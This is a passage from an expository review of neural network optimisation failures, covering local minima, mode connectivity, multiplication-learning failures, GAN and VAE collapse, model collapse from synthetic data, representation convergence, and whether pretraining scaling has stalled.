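| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

In the smallest case, with six neurons, five each end up close to their own target neuron. The sixth points away from its target, and the other five each compensate slightly for it. No small change to this arrangement improves it.

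In the table, runs got stuck more often when the target and the trained network grew together, which complicates the idea that larger networks avoid bad minima. Giving the trained network more neurons than the target helped, and two extra were enough in every case Safran and Shamir tried, though they tested only up to 20 neurons. For text, nobody knows how many neurons would count as extra.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved a much more general result. It covers networks of any depth that output a single number and have at least two neurons in each hidden layer and an activation function with a straight segment, such as ReLU. Under broad conditions on the loss, such a network has infinitely many bad local minima for every target that is not a linear function.

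A network can have a poor local optimum where it computes only a linear function. This happens when the weights keep every neuron on one straight segment of its activation function for all of the data, and make the network the best linear function for the task. Any small enough change to the weights leaves every neuron on the same segment, so the network stays linear and can't improve. Weights elsewhere in parameter space that use the nonlinearity do better.

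Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, used the same construction on an ordinary image classifier. They trained a linear model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and got a loss of 1.57. They then set up a multilayer network to imitate that model and trained it as usual, which lowered its loss only from 1.5702 to 1.5699. The same kind of network reached a loss of 0.006 when trained from the standard random start.

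Goldblum and colleagues also tried cruder bad starting points. When they added 20 to every initial bias (the constant added to a neuron's input), the final loss was 2.33, slightly worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability. They concluded that poor settings easily lead to bad minima, and that training usually avoids these minima because people have spent years refining initialisation and optimisers.

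### How both sets of results can be true

The theorems and counterexamples seem to conflict mainly because people use them to answer different questions. Christof and Kowalczyk ask whether bad minima exist and show that they do in a very broad class of networks. A single bad minimum is enough to prove existence, even if no training run ever goes near it.

Christof and Kowalczyk's result is compatible even with Venturi and colleagues' theorem for wide networks. The bad minima they construct form large flat sheets, on which every small change leaves the loss the same or higher. In a wide enough network, a path can cross the sheet at constant loss and then go down from another part of it, so these points are local minima but don't lie at the bottom of a spurious valley. Gradient descent would still stop there, because the slope is zero and gives no direction for crossing the sheet.

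The saddle-point and spin-glass arguments address a separate question, which is how common bad minima are compared with saddles or good minima. This doesn't tell us how likely training is to end in a bad minimum, because training doesn't pick a point of zero gradient at random. It starts from weights drawn from a particular distribution and follows the slope, so most runs could end in bad minima even if these are rare, or all runs could avoid them even if they are common.

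Developers need to know which minima training can reach from a standard initialization. Goldblum and colleagues' network had terrible minima, but training from a standard initialization avoided them. Safran and Shamir also used a standard initialization, and up to 94 per cent of their runs got stuck. Venturi and colleagues proved that, for most nonlinear activation functions, some data distributions produce spurious valleys at any width. But for ReLU and similar functions, they proved that a random initialization in a wide network very probably has a downhill path to a loss near the global minimum, and that the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to width. Showing that gradient descent follows that path would require a proof of convergence.

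### Paths between separately trained networks

If large networks had many isolated valleys, two separate training runs should end in different ones, and they seem to if we look only along the straight line between the two trained networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and tested the networks along that line. On CIFAR-10, the worst test error was 66 to 90 per cent, depending on the architecture, and guessing would give 90 per cent.

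But a path with a single bend avoids the barrier. It runs straight from one trained network to the bend, then straight to the other network. Garipov and colleagues started the bend halfway between the networks. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce it. After enough steps, training loss and test error were nearly constant along the whole path.

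Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths using a method from chemistry that pulls a chain of points towards lower loss. The networks at the two ends of a path computed different functions, since in the larger architectures at most 70 per cent of the test images that one network got wrong were also errors for the other. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima probably belong to one connected low-loss region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later joined many trained networks at once through multidimensional low-loss regions.

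Spare parameters help explain how gradient descent can avoid getting stuck in large networks. E and colleagues cite a result by Cooper that, in an over-parameterised network with m parameters, the settings that fit n training examples exactly form a surface with m − n dimensions. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that leaves 950,000 dimensions in which to go around an obstacle.

Small networks can have very different loss surfaces from large ones. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which high barriers separated the minima of a network with three hidden neurons, and disappeared when the researchers added more neurons. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) followed paths from local minima to a global minimum in a network with 136 weights. The surface was flat and slightly bumpy until a sudden drop close to the global minimum, so the slope was almost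 no help in finding it. Researchers in the 1980s were probably right that gradient descent could get stuck in the small networks they had.

A low-loss path between two solutions of similar quality shows that they are not in separate valleys. It is weaker evidence that either solution is close to the best achievable, since two points on a high plateau would also have a flat path between them. This matters little in the image experiments, because such networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. It matters more for language models, because their loss never gets near zero and the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

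### Evidence from language models

The simplest test for a language model is to repeat a training run with a different random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five such runs with 300 million parameters, whose final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Even if the loss were as low as 2, that would be 0.4 per cent of it. By comparison, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

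Other groups have found similar results. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds, though a few runs were outliers. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), the final losses of a model with 111 million parameters barely varied, except when the highest learning rate was held constant. In that case, the loss sometimes spiked during training, and some runs never fully recovered.

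Two models can have the same average loss and still make different predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) therefore compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to each token. The models first became more alike and then moved apart. Later in training, the larger ones slowly converged again, while the smaller ones never did. This fits the older finding that the starting point matters less in bigger networks. The pattern doesn't hold for every skill, since Zhao and colleagues found that the seed alone could determine whether a small transformer learned to add long numbers.

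Researchers have also begun to measure the curvature of the loss during pretraining. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, worked mainly with models of 93 and 170 million parameters. Developers normally start a run with warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate. When Zhou and colleagues cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then plateaued for a while at every learning rate they tried.

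Steps that were too long caused the plateau, though it could be mistaken for a local minimum. In a valley with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, one step lands exactly on the bottom if λ = 10, but if λ = 25 the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further away on the other side. Curvature was very high just after training began and then fell quickly, so a learning rate that was too high at step 16 was safe soon afterwards. A longer warmup avoids the problem.

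Later in training, the batch size mattered more. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise led to wider valleys, while large batches reached a lower loss in narrower ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small batches and increasing the batch size late in the run. If a run seems to have finished, its loss may still fall when the developer reduces the noise. The paper's theory of this phase assumes that the model is already near a global minimum, so the theory can't be used as evidence that the model is near one.

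Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, studied much bigger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they moved all the parameters in a random direction, benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. That distance was greater in larger models. Some of this flatness comes from pass-or-fail scoring, since measures based on the models' probabilities changed smoothly. They argue that scoring is not the whole explanation, because within that distance the models often worded their answers differently and still got them right.

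They also searched for the most harmful direction, and a short move along it destroyed performance on every benchmark. Random sampling would almost never find that direction or a rare one that lowers the loss, so random nudges are a weak test of whether a large network is at a minimum.

When a large language model's loss levels off, an unlucky starting point is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Every run with the same architecture, optimiser and data could still miss the same better solution, and comparing seeds would not reveal this. To find out, researchers would have to reach the better solution another way, as they have done with small transformers that fail to learn long multiplication.

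## Failures in generative models that more scale does not cure

### Learning to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model was given the two factors and had to write the eight digits of the answer, units first. It soon learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits in between. After 13 passes through the data it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers, and it was no better after 60. A network with 12 layers stalled on the same digits at about the same accuracy.

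A shorter product, 123 × 456 = 56,088, shows why the middle is the hard part.

| Column | Products to add | Total with carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×6 = 18 | 18 | 8, carry 1 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 2×6 = 27 | 28 | 8, carry 2 |
| Hundreds | 3×4 + 2×5 + 1×6 = 28 | 30 | 0, carry 3 |
| Thousands | 2×4 + 1×5 = 13 | 16 | 6, carry 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 1×4 = 4 | 5 | 5 |

The units digit depends on one product of two digits. The hundreds digit depends on the three products in its own column and, through carries, on the three in the columns to its right. When both factors have four digits, the thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 products, and the next three digits depend on 13, 15 and 16. The leading digit also depends on all 16 in principle, but a rough estimate of the result's size is usually enough to determine it.

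Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer network with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included written working between the question and the answer. After every pass, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer were left. By then the task was the same one that the first network had failed, and this network got 100 per cent of the test products right.

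Its first layer learned to pick out pairs of digits and store information about their product at various positions in the text. The second layer collected the stored products needed for each answer digit. The failed network had no such arrangement. When the experimenters swapped a digit in one of the factors, the network's middle answer digits did not respond as they should have.

The team also found a cure that needs no written working. They added a second loss to train part of the second layer to predict the running total for each column (the "total with carry" in the table), and the two-layer network then reached 99 per cent.

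The same network can represent a nearly perfect solution, so ordinary training had settled on a poor local optimum. Nobody showed that it was a strict local minimum. Bai and colleagues tracked losses and gradients but not curvature, and the middle digits still produced gradients when their loss levelled off, so the network may have been on a plateau or near a saddle point.

The evidence about scale is also limited. Going from 2 layers to 12 is a small increase by modern standards, and Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95 per cent. Scale may solve most of the problem, but it takes far more computation than a two-layer network with a better training signal. A deployed chatbot can also avoid the problem by writing out the steps or using a calculator.

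### The same problem on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replied that multiplication is hard for transformers because people lay it out as a line of digits, which puts the digits that have to be combined far apart. Wei instead used a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds bit i of one binary factor times bit j of the other. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, and carries move one place along that column, so every cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

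A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in the tests.

The network had a lot of help, though. The grid supplies all the partial products at the start, so the network only has to add them up. An extra input marks each cell's value as odd or even, which makes a binary carry much easier to learn. The training data also gives the correct next state of the grid for every step, while Bai and colleagues' failed network was trained only on final answers.

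Wei gave the same grid and the same training to five other designs, including transformers. All five learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to apply it repeatedly to longer numbers. They had already reached the training target, so they weren't stuck in training. Wei shows that the difficulty depends on the layout, the architecture and the supervision, but doesn't test whether Bai and colleagues' transformer was at a local optimum. The two papers are compatible, because a problem can be easy in one layout and still trap gradient descent in another.

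Wei also cites Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent by combining techniques such as reversing the digits, adding depth and starting with shorter numbers. This is further evidence that transformers can represent the solution and that whether they learn it depends on the training recipe.

### Image generators that repeat themselves

Some failures come from the training objective. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading kind of image generator before diffusion models, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator's parameters to make the discriminator do worse. In mode collapse, named after the statistical term for a peak of a distribution, the generator produces only a few kinds of image, or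 even a single one.

Cross-entropy discourages language models from leaving out kinds of real text, because a model that gives almost no probability to some kind of text incurs a large penalty whenever that text comes up. A GAN's generator is not directly penalized for leaving out a kind of image. Reinforcement learning removes the protection that cross-entropy gives language models, and can narrow a model's strategies.

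In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) worked out the smallest possible case, in which the real data are two images, A and B, and the generator produces two images. The table shows the generator's loss against the best possible discriminator under the standard objective and an alternative that compares each generated image with a paired real image.

| Generated images | Standard loss | Paired loss |
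|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 |
| A and something else | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| A and A | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| A and B | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Suppose the generator has collapsed and produces A twice. To reach the best state, one copy has to change gradually into B, and on the way it matches neither real image. This raises the standard loss from −0.477 to −0.347, so the collapsed state is a strict local minimum. Two copies of A fool the discriminator better than one, because a picture that looks like A is now fake two times out of three. Under the paired loss, the second copy of A provides no benefit, so it can change without raising the loss.

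Sun and colleagues proved the same for any number n of distinct real images. The standard loss has nⁿ − n! bad strict local minima, or nearly 10 billion for ten images, while the paired loss always has a path to the global minimum that never goes uphill. These proofs assume an ideal discriminator and a generator that can move each image freely. They needed further assumptions to extend the results to the parameters of real networks.

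The trap also appeared in training. On data with two clusters, a standard GAN's generated points gathered around one cluster, and the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.48, as the calculation predicts. Training eventually escaped the trap, about three times faster with the paired loss. Wider networks also escaped faster.

Width also helped on small photographs. Sun and colleagues used FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. In one architecture, at a quarter of the usual width, a model trained with the standard loss scored 45.2 and one trained with the paired loss scored 31.3. At full width, the scores were 20.1 and 19.3. The added width removed most of the standard loss's disadvantage, at least by this measure.

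Even when a loss has a downhill path, training may not follow it. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent on the paired loss does not always converge, and added penalties that stop the discriminator from changing too sharply around real and generated images. They tested this on a set of stacked digits with exactly 1,000 modes. With both penalties and the same small network, the standard loss covered 693 modes and the paired loss covered all 1,000. With a penalty on real images alone, both losses diverged early in training. In this test, covering every mode required the paired loss and both penalties, but not a larger network.

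### Autoencoders that ignore their code

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is another kind of generative model. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, with some random noise added. Its decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. To make a new image, the software draws a random code from a standard bell curve and runs the decoder. Apart from a term that depends only on γ, the loss for one image is

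‖x − x̂‖² / (2γ) + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Here x is the image, x̂ is the reconstruction, and γ is the model's variance for the reconstruction error. The sum runs over the numbers in the code, and μ and σ are the encoder's mean and spread for each one. This second part keeps the codes close to the bell curve, and it is zero only if every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. In that case, called posterior collapse, the code is the same random noise for every image, so the decoder can only ignore it.

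Whether using the code lowers the total loss depends on γ. Suppose that using it lowers the squared error by 2 and adds 5 to the second part of the loss. If γ is 0.1, the first part falls by 10, so the total falls by 5. If γ is 1, the first part falls by only 1, so the total is lower when the code carries no information.

Most researchers blamed the second part of the loss, and a common remedy is to phase it in gradually during training. *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (2019) questions that diagnosis. The ELBO, the VAE's usual training objective, is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. For linear VAEs, the paper shows that collapsed solutions can be local optima even when training uses the exact log-probability, and that the ELBO adds no further local optima.

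*The Usual Suspects?* (2019) traces posterior collapse in deep VAEs to the underlying autoencoder, which can settle in a bad local minimum where its reconstructions are poor. The model then learns a large decoder variance γ to account for the errors, and the KL term in the loss pushes the latent code towards pure noise. Phasing that term in slowly doesn't help if the reconstructions are still poor afterwards. The paper suggests making the plain autoencoder easier to train, with a better architecture, initialization or training procedure.

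In this case, scaling up the network by adding layers could increase the reconstruction error on the training images, even with residual connections. A lack of capacity can't explain why a deeper network of this kind has a higher training error, so the likely cause is optimisation.

### Training on generated data

A model can also get worse because of its data. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when trained repeatedly on text generated by earlier models, which they called model collapse. The rare parts of the original distribution disappear first. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes the process as a feedback loop in which errors compound from one generation to the next.

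Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one in 10,000 phrases in a corpus is a particular phrase, and each new model learns the frequencies in 10,000 phrases generated by the previous one. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first generated corpus, and once it is missing it can't come back. After ten generations, the chance that it is gone is about 84 per cent. A real network does not simply count phrases, and it adds its own errors to those from sampling.

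Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep the old data when they train on model output. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model generate a new dataset of the same size, and used it to train a new model. When each new dataset replaced the last, the loss on held-out stories rose with every generation, at every model size. By the eighth generation, the largest model's stories contained made-up words. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

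More data was only part of the reason. When the team used generated datasets that grew at the same rate but left out the original stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories too, so "real" data in this experiment means only data from outside the loop.

They also analysed a chain of linear models, each fitted to noisy outputs from the one before. The table shows how much the added error builds up, as a multiple of the error from one generation.

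| What each generation trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated data | 10 | 100 | None |
| A larger generated dataset each time, no original data | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

In the last row, the newest batch is 1/i of the data at generation i, so an error in it moves the fit by about 1/i and the squared error grows by 1/i². These increases add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

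Keeping the data worked less well for VAEs trained on photographs of faces. In the team's experiments, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

Some of the later disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it only if the error grows without limit. Under the stricter test in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that test, keeping the original data may not be enough to prevent collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models trained on accumulated data did worse than a model trained on real data alone.

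*Context Collapse* (2026) describes "strong model collapse", the most worrying result for anyone extrapolating a scaling law. In theory, if as little as 0.1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. Making the model larger can worsen the problem, until it is large enough to fit its training data exactly. The paper also reports the opposing view that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups.

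By 2026, researchers broadly agreed on how to avoid model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that models trained on synthetic text from only a few sources are more fragile.

Another safeguard is to check the generated data before using it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates far more questions than it needs, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and gets the answers from a strong verified labeller. Each round of training then restarts from the original base model and uses all the verified data so far, so errors in one generation's parameters do not carry over to the next. The checker in reinforcement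 learning protects similarly, because it adds information from outside the model.

### Perfect training scores and poor generalisation

Some measurement of loss or variety reveals each of these failures. But the training loss is equally low at global minima that generalise well and at those that generalise badly, and *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows that ordinary training can end at a bad one. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which uses random batches.) The experimenters first trained an image classifier on random labels, which forced it to memorise the pictures, and then on the correct ones. It reached a global minimum of the training loss but generalised poorly.

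From ordinary random starting points, networks of the same kind reached global minima that generalised about equally well. The starting point therefore affects generalisation even when every run ends with a perfect training score, and gradient descent alone does not fully explain good generalisation. Standard regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, removed the harm caused by a bad starting point.

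This is easy to detect with held-out data and less of a danger in pretraining, where a large language model's training loss stays well above zero.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of networks that drew identical pictures in different ways, a difference that testing on held-out data could not reveal. The researchers call the disorder in the networks trained by gradient descent a *fractured entangled representation*. Single concepts are split into disconnected mechanisms, and separate concepts are entangled, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background.

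The main example is a picture of a skull. In the network that Picbreeder visitors bred, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye while leaving the picture recognisable as a skull. In the network trained by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, changing any one weight only distorted it. Its skull became symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

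Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning may explain this. The breeders came across left-right symmetry within the first 36 generations, long before anything looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in the loss rewarded drawing both sides with the same mechanism.

The comparison doesn't prove that gradient descent is to blame, because the bred networks also started small and people chose among them. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images without human guidance. The networks it built were more bloated than the originals, so aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the search method.

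Sheppard and colleagues have since shown that gradient descent can find more regular networks if the loss rewards regularity. They add a second network that compresses each neuron's activity across all inputs into as few as two numbers, then reconstructs the activity from them. The loss penalises the main network when the reconstruction is poor, which favours simple, regular patterns. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular parts.

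In Sheppard and colleagues' experiment on division modulo 97, the reduction in training steps was even larger, more than 100-fold, in runs without weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. The version that works on one neuron at a time is impractical for large datasets, but another version works on a whole layer's response to one input and should scale better. They leave large language models to future work.

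Kumar and colleagues' own evidence from large models comes mainly from prompting them. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time. A single mechanism for counting would not depend on what it counts. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with words in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

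These few examples rest on about three attempts each, and they have other explanations. Replacing words in a sentence is harder than replacing numbers because the model also tends to keep the grammar correct. Pictures of apes' hands may be rarer in the training data. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, perhaps because it had learned one general mechanism, or perhaps because it had seen enough examples to cover more cases separately. Kumar and colleagues accept both possibilities.

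They also cite studies of models' internals. One found that a transformer trained on the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules for particular arrangements of pieces. Another found that the language model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the size of the answer. These studies show that networks can give correct answers by untidy methods, but not how much better a tidier network of the same size would be.

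### Do representations converge as models grow?

There is also evidence that scale improves models' internal structure. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, their representations (the internal activity that stands for each input) become more alike, even when one model is trained on images and another on text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because the models seem to approach a shared statistical picture of the world. If the hypothesis is right, larger models' representations might depend less on the particulars of how each was trained.

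Researchers test it by running photographs through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then comparing the results. One measure is how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike on such measures for purely statistical reasons. First, measures of the overall arrangement give even unrelated models a score above zero, and that score rises with network width. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

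To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, then remeasured the similarity, which could now only be due to chance. They repeated this many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling usually gives. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

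*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which tested dozens of pretrained vision and language models, argues that studies disagree partly because they use different standards of similarity. For example, agreement about which items are neighbours seems to collapse as the test set grows, at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together, which makes the test stricter.

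*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some convergence between models. It argues that pretraining learns the association between an input and its context, such as an image and its caption, or a text and the words before it. The strongest parts of that association are a property of the data, so any large enough model trained on the same association should find them. In this theory, convergence is a sign that models have captured those parts, after which making them bigger adds little and further progress needs a better choice of context.

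Even strong convergence would not refute Kumar and colleagues. Two models can both place a photograph of a duck close to one of a goose and still use many disconnected mechanisms to do it. The two skull networks produce identical images but are organised quite differently inside. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar internal structures in different models are not enough to show that those structures represent the world.

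Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis is harder to test in large language models than convergence is, because nobody has a well-organised model of that size to compare with an ordinary one.

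## Whether scaling has stalled or the approach is a dead end

The failures described so far occur in particular models and training setups. Some researchers make claims about the whole field. One is that scaling has stalled, so bigger training runs no longer improve models much. Another is that the field has settled on an approach that can't match the results a different one would achieve.

### The case for a stall

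Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public human writing contains about 300 trillion usable tokens, and that the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. The training would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, some 46,000 times as many as Chinchilla took.

Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens of text is enough for only 150 billion parameters, and the developer runs out of text at a hundredth of the compute that the Chinchilla rule would allow.

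*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text for up to four passes works nearly as well as using fresh text, but that further passes help less and less. Even adding fresh text may not improve models much more. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 1.4 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the part of the loss due to limited data from 0.075 to 0.011.

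The formula doesn't account for better text. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. They measured how much compute each improvement saved in reaching a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the better collections reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If better data has driven pretraining progress this much, running short of data is a serious threat. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can fill the gap, though they have no particular reason to think it can't.

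OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, its standard model. On AIME 2024, GPT-4.5 scored 37 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for o3-mini, a smaller model with heavy RL training. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

In January 2025, Caputo had already written in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that pretraining might be reaching its limits and that the major companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's own figures, published much later, support this surprisingly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly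 all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

### What exactly would have stalled

People who say that scaling has hit a wall may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that loss no longer follows the fitted scaling law, that a developer's compute has stopped growing, or that reducing loss further is no longer worth the money.

A scaling law fails if a well-executed training run ends with a loss clearly above the predicted curve. Checking this requires each run's compute as well as its loss, and a chart of loss against calendar time leaves out compute. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10 per cent. If a developer's compute grows tenfold a year, the loss falls by 10 per cent a year. If compute only doubles each year, the loss falls by 3 per cent a year. On a chart of loss against time, the slower decline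 looks like a stall, although every run is exactly on the predicted curve.

Whether lower loss is worth its price depends on what else the money could buy. Even if GPT-4.5's loss was exactly what the scaling law predicted, customers could still have had good reason to prefer o3-mini. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) similarly argues that much of the progress on benchmarks has required costlier models, so rising scores may give a distorted picture of how much performance a dollar buys.

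### OpenAI's loss series

Outsiders had little direct evidence about frontier pretraining until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining trains a compressor, and that progress on compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI. He wants developers to adopt the loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

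The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI had already judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on internal code, because public test questions tend to leak into training data. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities are calculated from those losses.

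| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) adds that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the loss was below 0.8. The last row of the table is a forecast with little basis. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

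In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series by date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted.

The slow fitted line averages over two rather different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as the line falls over its whole length. So OpenAI's loss dropped quickly, stayed nearly flat for most of three years, and then dropped quickly again.

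Some of that shape could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the series may not correct for this. If the new tokens held 5 per cent more text on average, an equally good model would have a 5 per cent higher loss per token, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. A flat line across the switch would then mean that the model had improved. Ord suspects that the shape as a whole is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

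Ord also objected that recent developers put more code into training, so measuring loss on code makes recent models look better than they are. Ivanov provides some evidence on this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the losses of models with downloadable weights on three mixtures of data (web text, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, which makes Ord's objection less worrying, though OpenAI's training mix could still be unusual.

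If the steep fall is real, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it then fixed the problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

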